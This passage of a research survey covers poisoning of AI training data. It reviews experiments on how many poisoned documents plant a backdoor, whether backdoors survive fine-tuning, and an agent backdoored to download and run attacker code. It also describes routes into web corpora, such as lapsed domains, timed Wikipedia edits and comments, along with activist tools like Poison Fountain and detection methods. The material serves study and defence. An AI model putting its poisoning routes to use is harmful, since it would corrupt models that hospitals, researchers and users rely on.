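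The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of prompts that lacked the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The clean examples had taught the model not to produce the backdoor behavior without the trigger. An attacker who poisons pretraining data does not need to add clean examples, because clean text always vastly outnumbers the poison.

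In some experiments, clean data made a backdoor stronger. For *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The requests all came from a user with the same first name. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from data that a copy of itself has produced. A copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never if it did not. More training on the poisoned lists alone did not make it answer in German. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and was zero when all of it was.

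Neither hypothesis predicts this. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every training example contains both the task and the trigger, nothing in the data separates their effects. The model tends to associate the trait with the task, so the trait doesn't appear when someone asks about something else. Adding clean examples of the same task weakens that association, and the model links the trait to the trigger instead. They illustrate this with a simple regression model, and they found a similar effect in an image classifier that involved no copied traits. The clean data has to resemble the poison, though. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect, so it may be uncommon in a varied corpus. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

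For general degradation, the share is the natural quantity. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of tokens, the relative increase was approximately

Δ(ε) ≈ C ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the data. Training minimises an average over the whole mixture, so ε determines how strongly the poison pulls the parameters away from their best values for clean text. In a simple smooth model, a would be 2: the parameters move by an amount proportional to ε, but the loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage grows only with the square of that movement. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The researchers attribute this to the large part that rare examples play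 in language. They did not measure backdoors, and their result doesn't conflict with those of Souly and colleagues. A fixed amount of junk should do less and less general damage as a corpus grows, while a backdoor installed with the same amount may be unaffected.

### What further training removes

The 250-document result describes models that have only been pretrained. When Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned Pythia models more clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. They could not explain why. Clean training can also help the attacker for a while, because a model that stops reacting to strings that merely resemble the trigger has a backdoor that is harder to find by accident. In one experiment, the poisoned model reacted to such strings at first but quickly stopped during clean training, while the real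 trigger lost its effect much more slowly.

Fine-tuning was a more effective remedy in some of Souly and colleagues' tests. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, attack success fell almost to zero. They also simulated safety training for the language-switching backdoor by teaching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced attack success to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. This test favoured the defender, because the training opposed exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know. The researchers say they have not tested realistic post-training.

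Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it directly opposed the one backdoor that failed to persist in Zhang and colleagues' study. However, the trigger still changed the poisoned models' behaviour and often made them incoherent, so the models may have been too weak to learn the attack properly. In earlier work, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training, but they had installed them by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of malicious data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can erase an agent's backdoor, leave part of it, leave it intact or redirect it. Developers therefore cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor.

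### A backdoor that survived into an agent

In the most complete test so far, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. The attacker could add documents to the pretraining data but had no control over anything later.

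The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might naturally include in a request. The test paths did not appear in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned the general pattern rather than specific paths.

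In the headline results, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. By that measure, the largest model's success rate was 92.7% with the ordinary text and 10.5% with the rare string. The table also gives the share of single attempts that succeeded. All figures are averages of three training runs, measured after the final stage of post-training.

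| Parameters | Ordinary text: at least 1 of 32 | Ordinary text: single attempt | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the lenient measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent with many users, but trying the same prompt 32 times is different from trying 32 different prompts. If every attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. Retrying most of the others would probably not have helped much.

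Post-training revealed this backdoor more than it removed it. In the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger, average success on the 32-attempt measure was 30.2% after pretraining, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and then hardly changed. According to the researchers, success was lower at first because the base model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. A developer who tested only the base model could have missed the backdoor. Ordinary tests of the finished agent would not have revealed it either, because the agent's scores on clean tasks matched those of an unpoisoned model.

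How the documents presented the behaviour also mattered. The figures above come from prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. When the poison was sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger, the largest model reached only 3.2% with ordinary text and roughly zero with the rare string.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison, using the largest model, the rare string and a single training run. At a poison rate of 0.0005% of tokens, or about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the finished agent issued the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. The rate per attempt was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so some of the backdoor had survived, but it was far from reliable. A run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, which suggests that differences this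 small are noise.

They also tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the backdoor never worked after post-training. This does not necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, because the behaviour was harder, the measurement came after post-training, and the documents were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, 250 documents contain only 50,000 tokens, while the 2,500-document run is closer to Souly and colleagues' 420,000. None of these experiments shows whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of tokens in them.

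Some of the smaller runs fit neither hypothesis. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 32-attempt success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The middle model did better with 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens than it had on average with 500,000 in 100 billion. Each low-dose result comes from one run, so chance could explain the whole pattern. Even at the full dose, the middle model's success with ordinary text ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% between runs.

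### A preference that mostly faded

The training experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* had a different outcome. The researchers planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, that needed no trigger. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. They measured the preference by comparing the probabilities each model gave to two versions of an answer that differed only in the company they favoured.

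At a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, the preference shifted by 19.0 percentage points in the 1.3-billion-parameter base model, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning, the difference from a clean model was only 2.6 points. Larger models generally kept less of the shift, from about 40% in the smallest to less than 15% in the two largest, although the 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 points, less than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. With only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, differences of a point or two probably mean little.

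The amount of poison made little difference after fine-tuning. Cutting the rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, reduced the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter base model from 19.0 to 11.2 points, but after fine-tuning the shift was 2.3 points, compared with 2.6 at the higher rate. Removing the labels that marked each example as a question and answer made the poison less conspicuous, but this version had no lasting effect on the largest model, where the final shift was −0.3 points.

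### Why a trigger might help a behaviour last

One possible explanation for the contrast is that clean post-training data never contains the trigger, so nothing in it directly corrects what the model does when the trigger appears. A general preference affects the model's answers to ordinary questions, which post-training does change. This is conjecture, and clean data probably contains very little about Citroën and Renault either, so it is not obvious why it should correct the preference but not the triggered behaviour.

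The existing results also can't be explained simply by whether the behaviour had a trigger. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences without a trigger in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the preferences survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The dose does not seem to explain why this result differs from that of the Citroën experiment. Zhang and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens for 100 comparisons, or roughly a million each, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the Citroën experiment received about 52 million for a single pair of companies.

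Repetition might partly explain this. Those 52 million tokens came from only 40 short examples, so each must have appeared many thousands of times. The model may have learned those passages very well without learning a preference general enough to persist when the format changed. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues used thousands of different examples, and Hu and colleagues varied their documents by subject and style. No experiment has tested this explanation by changing only the variety of examples.

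Hu and colleagues, who compared prose with sample conversations, offer another conjecture. They think a conversation teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, whereas prose teaches something more like a belief, which the model can apply in a new format. This would fit the fading of the brand preference, since all of its examples were questions with answers. It would also mean that the form of the poison matters as much as the trigger. But the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues came from sample conversations and survived almost perfectly, so this can't be the whole explanation. Producing gibberish may be easier to learn and retain than producing a particular command.

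Some of the contrast comes from how the effects were measured. An average shift in preference includes every answer, while the headline figure for the agent counts 32 attempts as a success if even one works. Even so, the single-attempt success rate of 50.9% shows that at least one triggered behaviour persisted strongly.

### Models larger than those tested

No public experiment has poisoned the pretraining of a model at the scale of today's frontier systems. The largest model in these pretraining studies had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that researchers followed from poisoned pretraining through full post-training had 7 billion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document experiment planted gibberish, which does not prove that the same number could teach a frontier model to steal data. It is also uncertain how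 vulnerability changes with model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, but the brand preference was less persistent in larger models. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), ordinary backdoors took hold reliably only in the smallest model.

Frontier models also train on far more text per parameter than the models in Souly and colleagues' main experiments, which saw roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues trained their largest model on about 14 tokens per parameter, and they estimate that their runs were only 5% as long as a full training run for the open models they copied. Longer training gives a model more chance to forget the poison as it sees more clean text, but it also makes the model more capable, and a more capable model might learn a complicated backdoor more easily.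 Hu and colleagues add that nobody knows how well poison survives a stage of training on selected data between pretraining and post-training, like the one in Olmo 3.

JoyAI-LLM Flash trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, about 80 times as many as the largest model that Souly and colleagues tested. If only the number of poisoned documents matters, 250 would still be enough for a gibberish backdoor. If their share of the training data matters instead, matching the 0.00016% that worked at 13 billion parameters would take about 20,000. Both figures count only documents that reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance of that at about 0.13% for each web page where an attacker tries to post a comment. For simple backdoors, the evidence favours a fixed count, but only within the range that researchers have tested.

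## Whether an outsider can get poison into training data

In the experiments on dose and persistence, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. A stranger would have to get it there from outside. The argument that a stranger could poison a leading model has six premises:

1. The attacker can place text on the web.
2. A crawler collects the text.
3. The text survives curation.
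4. Enough of it remains to affect the model.
5. The effect survives post-training.
6. Someone using the model supplies the trigger or, if the poison is a false claim, asks about its subject.

A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, which may or may not survive post-training, and the attacker can choose a trigger that users are likely to supply. The remaining question is whether those documents can get from the web into the training set. The argument also requires all six premises to hold for the same text. Researchers have mostly tested them on different texts, so the conclusion is less certain than the individual premises.

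### Buying an address that a data set already lists

An attacker who posts something on the web usually can't know whether anyone will train on it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to remove most of that uncertainty. The first exploits the way many large image data sets are distributed. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, the maintainers publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The picture at an address can change between the day the maintainers list it and the day somebody downloads it. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that uses this gap split-view poisoning.

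The simplest version is to buy domain names that their owners have let lapse. The new owner then chooses which pictures later downloaders receive, while the captions stay the same. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01%, or roughly 40,000, of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. New data sets were vulnerable too. The maintainers of COYO-700M spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some domains had lapsed by the time it came out. On that day, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were on sale for less than $1,000 in total.

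To find out whether anyone still downloaded these data sets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each one and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and training an image-recognition model on the result. The model then misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time.

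After the researchers warned the maintainers of ten data sets, six began to publish a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The most popular download tool gained an option to reject files that don't match. This stops the attack for anyone who uses the option, but it can discard much of a data set. In one data set of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so a strict check would discard 62% of the remaining images. Most of those had probably just been resized or recompressed. Three large data sets that appeared after the paper's first release came without hashes.

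Split-view poisoning is a smaller threat to language models trained on Common Crawl, which archives the pages themselves. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can influence the next crawl but can't alter the pages already in the archive.

### Editing an encyclopedia just before the snapshot

The second route requires an attacker to control a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and publishes regular snapshots instead. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever the article contained when the copying process reached it. An attacker can time an edit to fall just before that moment, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

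The researchers could predict when the snapshot process would reach a given Wikipedia article, usually to within about 30 minutes, because the process was regular. From these predictions and 18 months of records on how fast editors reverse bad changes, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those languages were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias tend to have more predictable snapshots, and models for those languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

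The researchers made no edits, and their figures leave out the account bans and rate limits that would probably stop anyone who tried this on thousands of articles. A few edits to obscure articles are a more realistic threat and would cost almost nothing.

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia researchers about the problem and suggested either copying the articles in random order or delaying each snapshot so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. They estimate that a one-day delay would let editors catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. The Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper does not report that Wikipedia adopted either remedy.

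### Commenting on other people's pages

Most training text comes from sources other than image lists and Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues asked how often a comment left on an ordinary web page would end up in a training set. They split the process into stages and estimated each one using pages from Common Crawl.

| Stage | How they estimated it | Share that passes |
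|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | Searched 181,857 pages for signs of comment software | 3.4% |
| The comment is in the extracted text | Replaced real comments in stored pages with planted ones, then ran a text extractor | 71.9% |
| The page survives curation | Applied the filters used for Olmo 3's training data | 5.5% |

Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the final corpus would have to make roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013).

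That number counts every page drawn from the crawl as an attempt, and about 97% of those pages have no comment section. An attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). Posting them may be harder than this estimate implies, because in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts from people without an account.

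A comment's content had little effect on whether its page passed the filters. Pages with planted comments survived curation 5.5% of the time, and the same pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. The filters score whole documents, so a short comment can get through because the article it appears on is good. One page passed easily with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. For the same reason, polishing the comment helps the attacker little. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, survival did not improve significantly.

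Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to a modern corpus. But an attacker would reach that many only by trying every page in the crawl.

The 0.13% estimate comes from a simulation. The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, so no moderator or spam filter could delete them. The calculation also assumes that the crawler will return while the comment is still there, because the sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already collected. The curation stage is based on one open pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more or less strictly. The figure is therefore a rough guide to the order of magnitude for one kind of developer.

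In the same analysis, the researchers ruled out advertisements as a route, though these also let strangers put content on other people's sites. Among more than a million advertising slots in stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, and advertisements load only afterwards. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but the content sat in separate frames that text extraction doesn't reach. The little text they found came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

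### Text that survives may not be text that works

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues ran four kinds of poison through this step. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while a false or biased claim in plain English survived in 65.3%. When the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents and the harmful answer in 70%.

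Rewriting destroys gibberish like that in the 250 documents, which weakens the link between that result and the comment estimate. Plain claims survive rewriting much better, but the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded after fine-tuning.

The planted comments were also much shorter than the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment, averaging 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens. If the attack's success depends on the total number of poisoned tokens, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, and so would have to post more than 200,000. The number of posts required could therefore be anywhere between 6,300 and 200,000. Automated software could post either number, but the larger campaign would be much easier to notice.

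### Publishing the pages oneself

An attacker with more resources can run whole websites instead of posting comments. State media show how much text a determined publisher can get into a corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million articles from state-controlled outlets in FineWeb, a family of filtered public training sets. Such outlets supply a substantial share of the web data in several languages with little text online, and as much as 17.8% in Uyghur.

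Most of these articles are not poisoning in the sense used here, since their publishers were presumably writing for human readers. They do show that text from organised publishers reaches training data in bulk and gets past general quality filters. Developers can filter such text by source, but only once someone has exposed the source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers screened their data for Russian state propaganda. They cite a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024.

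Honest publishers are making their text harder to collect. Between 2023 and 2024, over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in one widely used corpus became fully off limits to AI crawlers, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Propagandists have no reason to block crawlers, so their share of the text crawlers can still collect could rise even if they write nothing new.

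### Contractors, volunteers and shared data sets

Outsiders have a more direct route into fine-tuning data, because developers often collect it straight from people. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes two ways of collecting it. Contributors may submit finished examples, as human contractors did for GSM8K, a set of math problems. Or a provider may host a chatbot and keep the conversations, as the makers of WildChat did. People who submit examples control both the question and the answer, while people who chat control only the question, because the hosted model writes the reply.

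Furukawa and Oprea studied an attacker who wants to steal data instead of spreading falsehoods. The attacker contributes examples that teach the model to recite training questions when someone asks for a question on a given topic. With 50 such examples among about 5,000 honest ones, the share of other contributors' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in a 14-billion-parameter model. The attacker needed no access to the model beyond its ordinary text output. The best filter they tried scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 means finding every poisoned example with no false alarms. Unlike an attacker who plants text on the web, this one doesn't depend on a crawler collecting it, but the experiment assumes that the provider accepts the contributions.

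The risk from insiders and shared data sets is harder to assess, because there seems to be no estimate for it comparable to the one for comments. Its absence from the headline figures does not mean it is small. Carlini and colleagues assume in their defences that the maintainers are honest and that nobody has tampered with the list. If an employee or intruder poisoned a data set before the maintainers computed its hashes, the data set would pass every later check. Anyone can also publish a poisoned data set on a public repository and wait for developers to use it.

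### Poisoning as protest and self-defence

Some people poison data openly and think they are right to. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal by Northwestern University researchers that the public bargain with companies by withholding data or giving them meaningless or harmful data. One existing example was a browser extension that clicks on every advertisement to confuse Google's profile of the user.

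Nightshade, a tool for artists, applies this to image generators. It changes a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but a model trained on the picture learns the wrong thing. Ben Zhao, whose group developed it, told Communications of the ACM that if a company scrapes enough altered cat pictures, its model will draw dogs when someone asks for a cat. *Nightshade* (2023) presents such tools as a way to encourage model trainers and content owners to negotiate licences.

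In the laboratory, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt one prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. So few are enough presumably because they only have to outweigh other pictures of the same subject. Artists quickly adopted the tool for making these alterations, which had 250,000 downloads in five days. Later research on protective image alterations found that they weaken when model trainers adapt to them, or even apply simple processing such as enlarging the image. A company can develop these countermeasures after it has copied the pictures, when the artist can no longer update them.

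Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, has a broader aim. According to Futurism, its organisers "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity. They think regulation can't stop a technology already so widespread. Website owners who take part configure their servers to send AI crawlers to the project's feed, which generates new text and code with deliberate mistakes for each request. A source in the group said its members work for major US AI companies.

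Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the feed and checked 322 by hand. Of those, 68.0% contained an invented fact, a misused programming function, faulty logic or a similar defect, so about a third of the supposed poison was harmless. When they ran the code samples through the public filters used for StarCoder2, a programming model, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check a document's form, not whether it is correct. Another tool traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. A trivial change in punctuation raised the share of its output that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

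Poisoned text that can pass the filters matters only if a crawler collects it. In six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's feed, all from the address that its developer runs. It stored none from the one independent deployment that the researchers could check. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected far more, but the companies don't publish what they fetch. The code filters are also a slightly artificial test, because StarCoder2 was trained on files from code repositories, not web pages. However, another activist tool already uploads poisoned code to GitHub.

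There is no evidence so far that Poison Fountain has changed any model, and its design makes a large effect unlikely. In the 250-document result that supporters of poisoning often cite, every poisoned document taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors differ from page to page, so they are very unlikely to create a backdoor. They could only make a model worse in general, and that effect depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, which is negligible at 14 documents among billions.

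Three academics at Monash University, writing in Stuff (2026), defend some poisoning as civil disobedience and compare it to the damage workers did to machinery in labour disputes. They argue that if governments allow AI companies to violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work, breaking the law in response may be justified. They concede that poisoners may face criminal penalties under US or British computer-misuse laws. Another significant problem, they say, is that people trust AI systems too much, so users may believe the resulting errors.

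TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says that poisoning may harm people other than its intended targets. Large AI companies clean their data carefully, while the specialised models that hospitals and banks use often draw on narrower data with fewer checks. Researchers who rely on Common Crawl because they can't afford their own crawler are similarly exposed.

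These objections apply much more strongly to Poison Fountain than to Nightshade. An artist who alters a picture mainly affects developers who train on it, usually without permission, and they can avoid the damage by licensing images or not using them. Someone who spreads faulty code or false facts cannot choose which models learn them or who will later rely on those models' answers.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

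In the clearest confirmed case of an activist tool reaching training data, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that one page of nonsense from Nepenthes, a crawler trap released in January 2025, had passed through Common Crawl into FineWeb. They also verified 564 distinct documents from three such tools in the 2026 crawls, including the 14 from Poison Fountain. These documents entered the archives without any help from researchers, but nobody has shown that they affected a model.

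Carlini and colleagues looked for past split-view poisoning attacks by searching for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. In a data set of about three million images, they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, none of the domains they examined looked malicious. They proved that an outsider could use this method by buying domains themselves, but they served no poison from them. Graf and colleagues planted their comments only in copies of pages. There appears to be no public, confirmed case in which an outsider changed a leading model's behaviour through its pretraining data. An attack could have gone unnoticed, however, because a successful backdoor would stay hidden until someone triggered it, and companies rarely let outsiders search their training data.

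Activists have changed a live AI product's answers, but through search rather than training. In June 2026, members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after a bite from the vice president. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's search assistant then told users the president was dead. AdNews says the model absorbed the story, which suggests training, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* points to retrieval, since the answer cited a false news article as its source. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" its assistant, and corrected the answer. Reddit took no action against the group, saying its posts were clearly satire.

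## Detecting poisoned training data and poisoned models

A developer who suspects an attack may want to know whether a particular training example is poisoned, whether a data set contains any poison, or whether a finished model has learned from poisoned data. Answering one question doesn't settle the others. A data set can be poisoned even though every example looks harmless, and a model trained on poisoned data may have lost its backdoor in post-training. People who download a model usually can't see its training data, so they can only examine the model.

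### Small error rates in a large corpus

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor that made models output gibberish. A filter that finds 90% of the poisoned documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones (its false-alarm rate) would remove 225 poisoned documents and leave 25, but it would also discard about 10 million clean documents.

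That loss may be acceptable. Ettinger and colleagues discarded about two thirds of their web documents when they built Olmo 3, so losing another 1% would matter little. The loss would do more harm if the false alarms fell mainly on small languages or unusual subjects, which is a real risk with filters that flag anything unusual.

The attacker can respond by planting more poisoned documents. If they plant 2,500, the same filter leaves 250. In general, a filter with recall *r* lets through *n*(1 − *r*) of *n* poisoned documents. To get the same number through, the attacker must therefore plant 1/(1 − *r*) times as many, which is 10 times as many at 90% recall and 100 times as many at 99%. This is useful protection if every extra document costs money or risks exposure, but much less useful if software does the posting.

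The developer also can't use the filter to determine whether the corpus is poisoned. Only about one flagged document in 44,000 is poisoned, which is too few to find by hand. The poisoned documents add 225 flags, but the total for a clean corpus of this size would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3,000, so nobody would notice the increase.

### Outliers, spectral signatures and judges

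Outlier detection, the simplest kind of filter, works if the poisoned examples look unusual. Software converts each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples get similar numbers, and flags the examples far from the rest.

Furukawa and Oprea tried three such detectors on their crowdsourced math data, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 honest ones. They scored each detector by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned:

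F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best F1 score was 0.378, from a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%. About 61 poisoned examples would have stayed in the data, more than the 50 that had been enough for the attack to work. Even this score somewhat overstates what a real provider could achieve, because the researchers set the detectors to flag 2% of the data, the true poison rate, which a provider would not know. The best detector also reached this score only when it examined the answers alone, probably because the poisoned answers were themselves questions. It found no poisoned examples when it examined the questions alone.

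Spectral signatures are a way to find poison as a group. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal activity *h*ᵢ for each example *i*. After subtracting the average activity *h̄*, the defender finds the direction *v* in which the examples vary most, then gives each example the score

*s*ᵢ = ((*h*ᵢ − *h̄*) · *v*)²

If the poisoned examples all teach the same response, they may shift the activity in the same direction and get high scores, even if none is an outlier by itself. The defender then removes the examples with the highest scores. This only works if there is enough poison to influence the direction *v*, and a few hundred documents in a billion would be very unlikely to do that.

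Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a refined spectral method and activation clustering on image classifiers with 1% of the training data poisoned. Activation clustering divides the internal activity for each class into two groups and discards the smaller one. Against one backdoor, the two methods cut attack success from 91% to 12% and 4%, respectively. Against another, success stayed at 89–90%, almost the same as without a defence, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't predict whether these methods will work.

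Developers can also ask a language model to judge each training example. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that this can catch conventional poison. Its judge flagged every poisoned example in a standard backdoor data set, along with 6% of the clean ones. Furukawa and Oprea's judge, which assessed criteria including relevance, safety and privacy, found only 4.1% of the poisoned examples. Of the examples it flagged, 1.7% were poisoned, which is no better than choosing at random, since 1.9% of the whole data set was poisoned. A judge can recognise an example that is obviously harmful or strange, but it would presumably do badly on a plausible false claim about an obscure company, because it has no independent knowledge to check the claim against.

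### Starting from poison that someone has found

If a defender has already confirmed a few poisoned examples, SAGE can search for others like them. In the main tests, the defender had 22 verified images, 20 clean (two from each of ten classes) and two poisoned. SAGE compares every other training image with these 22, using a network trained on a separate data set to measure similarity. Each image's score is a weighted average of the verified labels, with 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean, and the verified images most similar to it count for much more. SAGE removes the image if its score is at least 0.5.

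Han, Atefi and colleagues put 500 poisoned images into a training set of 50,000. The images had correct labels but were slightly altered to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and cut the attack's success rate from as much as 100% to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, or about 0.5–1% of all the clean images. SAGE's detection and false-alarm rates are close to those of the hypothetical filter above. About half of its removals were correct only because as much as 1% of the training set was poisoned. In a web corpus, where poison would be much rarer, the same error rates would produce millions of false alarms, far outnumbering the poisoned items.

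SAGE's results were weaker in other tests. On a larger set of images with 200 classes, it found about half of the poison, which was still enough to reduce attack success from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoors, it reduced success from around 90% to between 13% and 46%. One rival method did better on all four, but it discarded so much clean data that the resulting classifiers were right only about half the time.

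The main difficulty is finding those first two poisoned images. Han, Atefi and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had altered pixels and correct labels. Many older defences instead assume a large set of images known to be clean, which annotators this unreliable can't guarantee. One of those defences performed worse than guessing when its 100 supposedly clean images included a single poisoned one. SAGE therefore seems more suited to cleaning up after poisoning has been discovered than to discovering it.

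Influence tracing also needs a starting point, in this case a bad output. The defender wants to know which training examples made the model produce it. Training on an example *z* changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on *z*. If η is the size of the training step, the loss on the output *x* changes by approximately

−η ∇L(*x*) · ∇L(*z*)

where each ∇L is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. When the two gradients point the same way, training on *z* made the output *x* more likely. Ranking the training data by this quantity should bring the responsible examples towards the top. It is expensive for large models because every candidate needs its own gradient, and the formula is only an approximation for one small step. It also can't find a backdoor that nobody has seen in action.

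### Looking for what the poison has in common

Filters mostly search for individual examples that seem wrong, so a careful attacker can evade them by making each example look normal. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for a property that would be harder for an attacker to remove. A small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples push it in the same direction, so those examples probably share some pattern.

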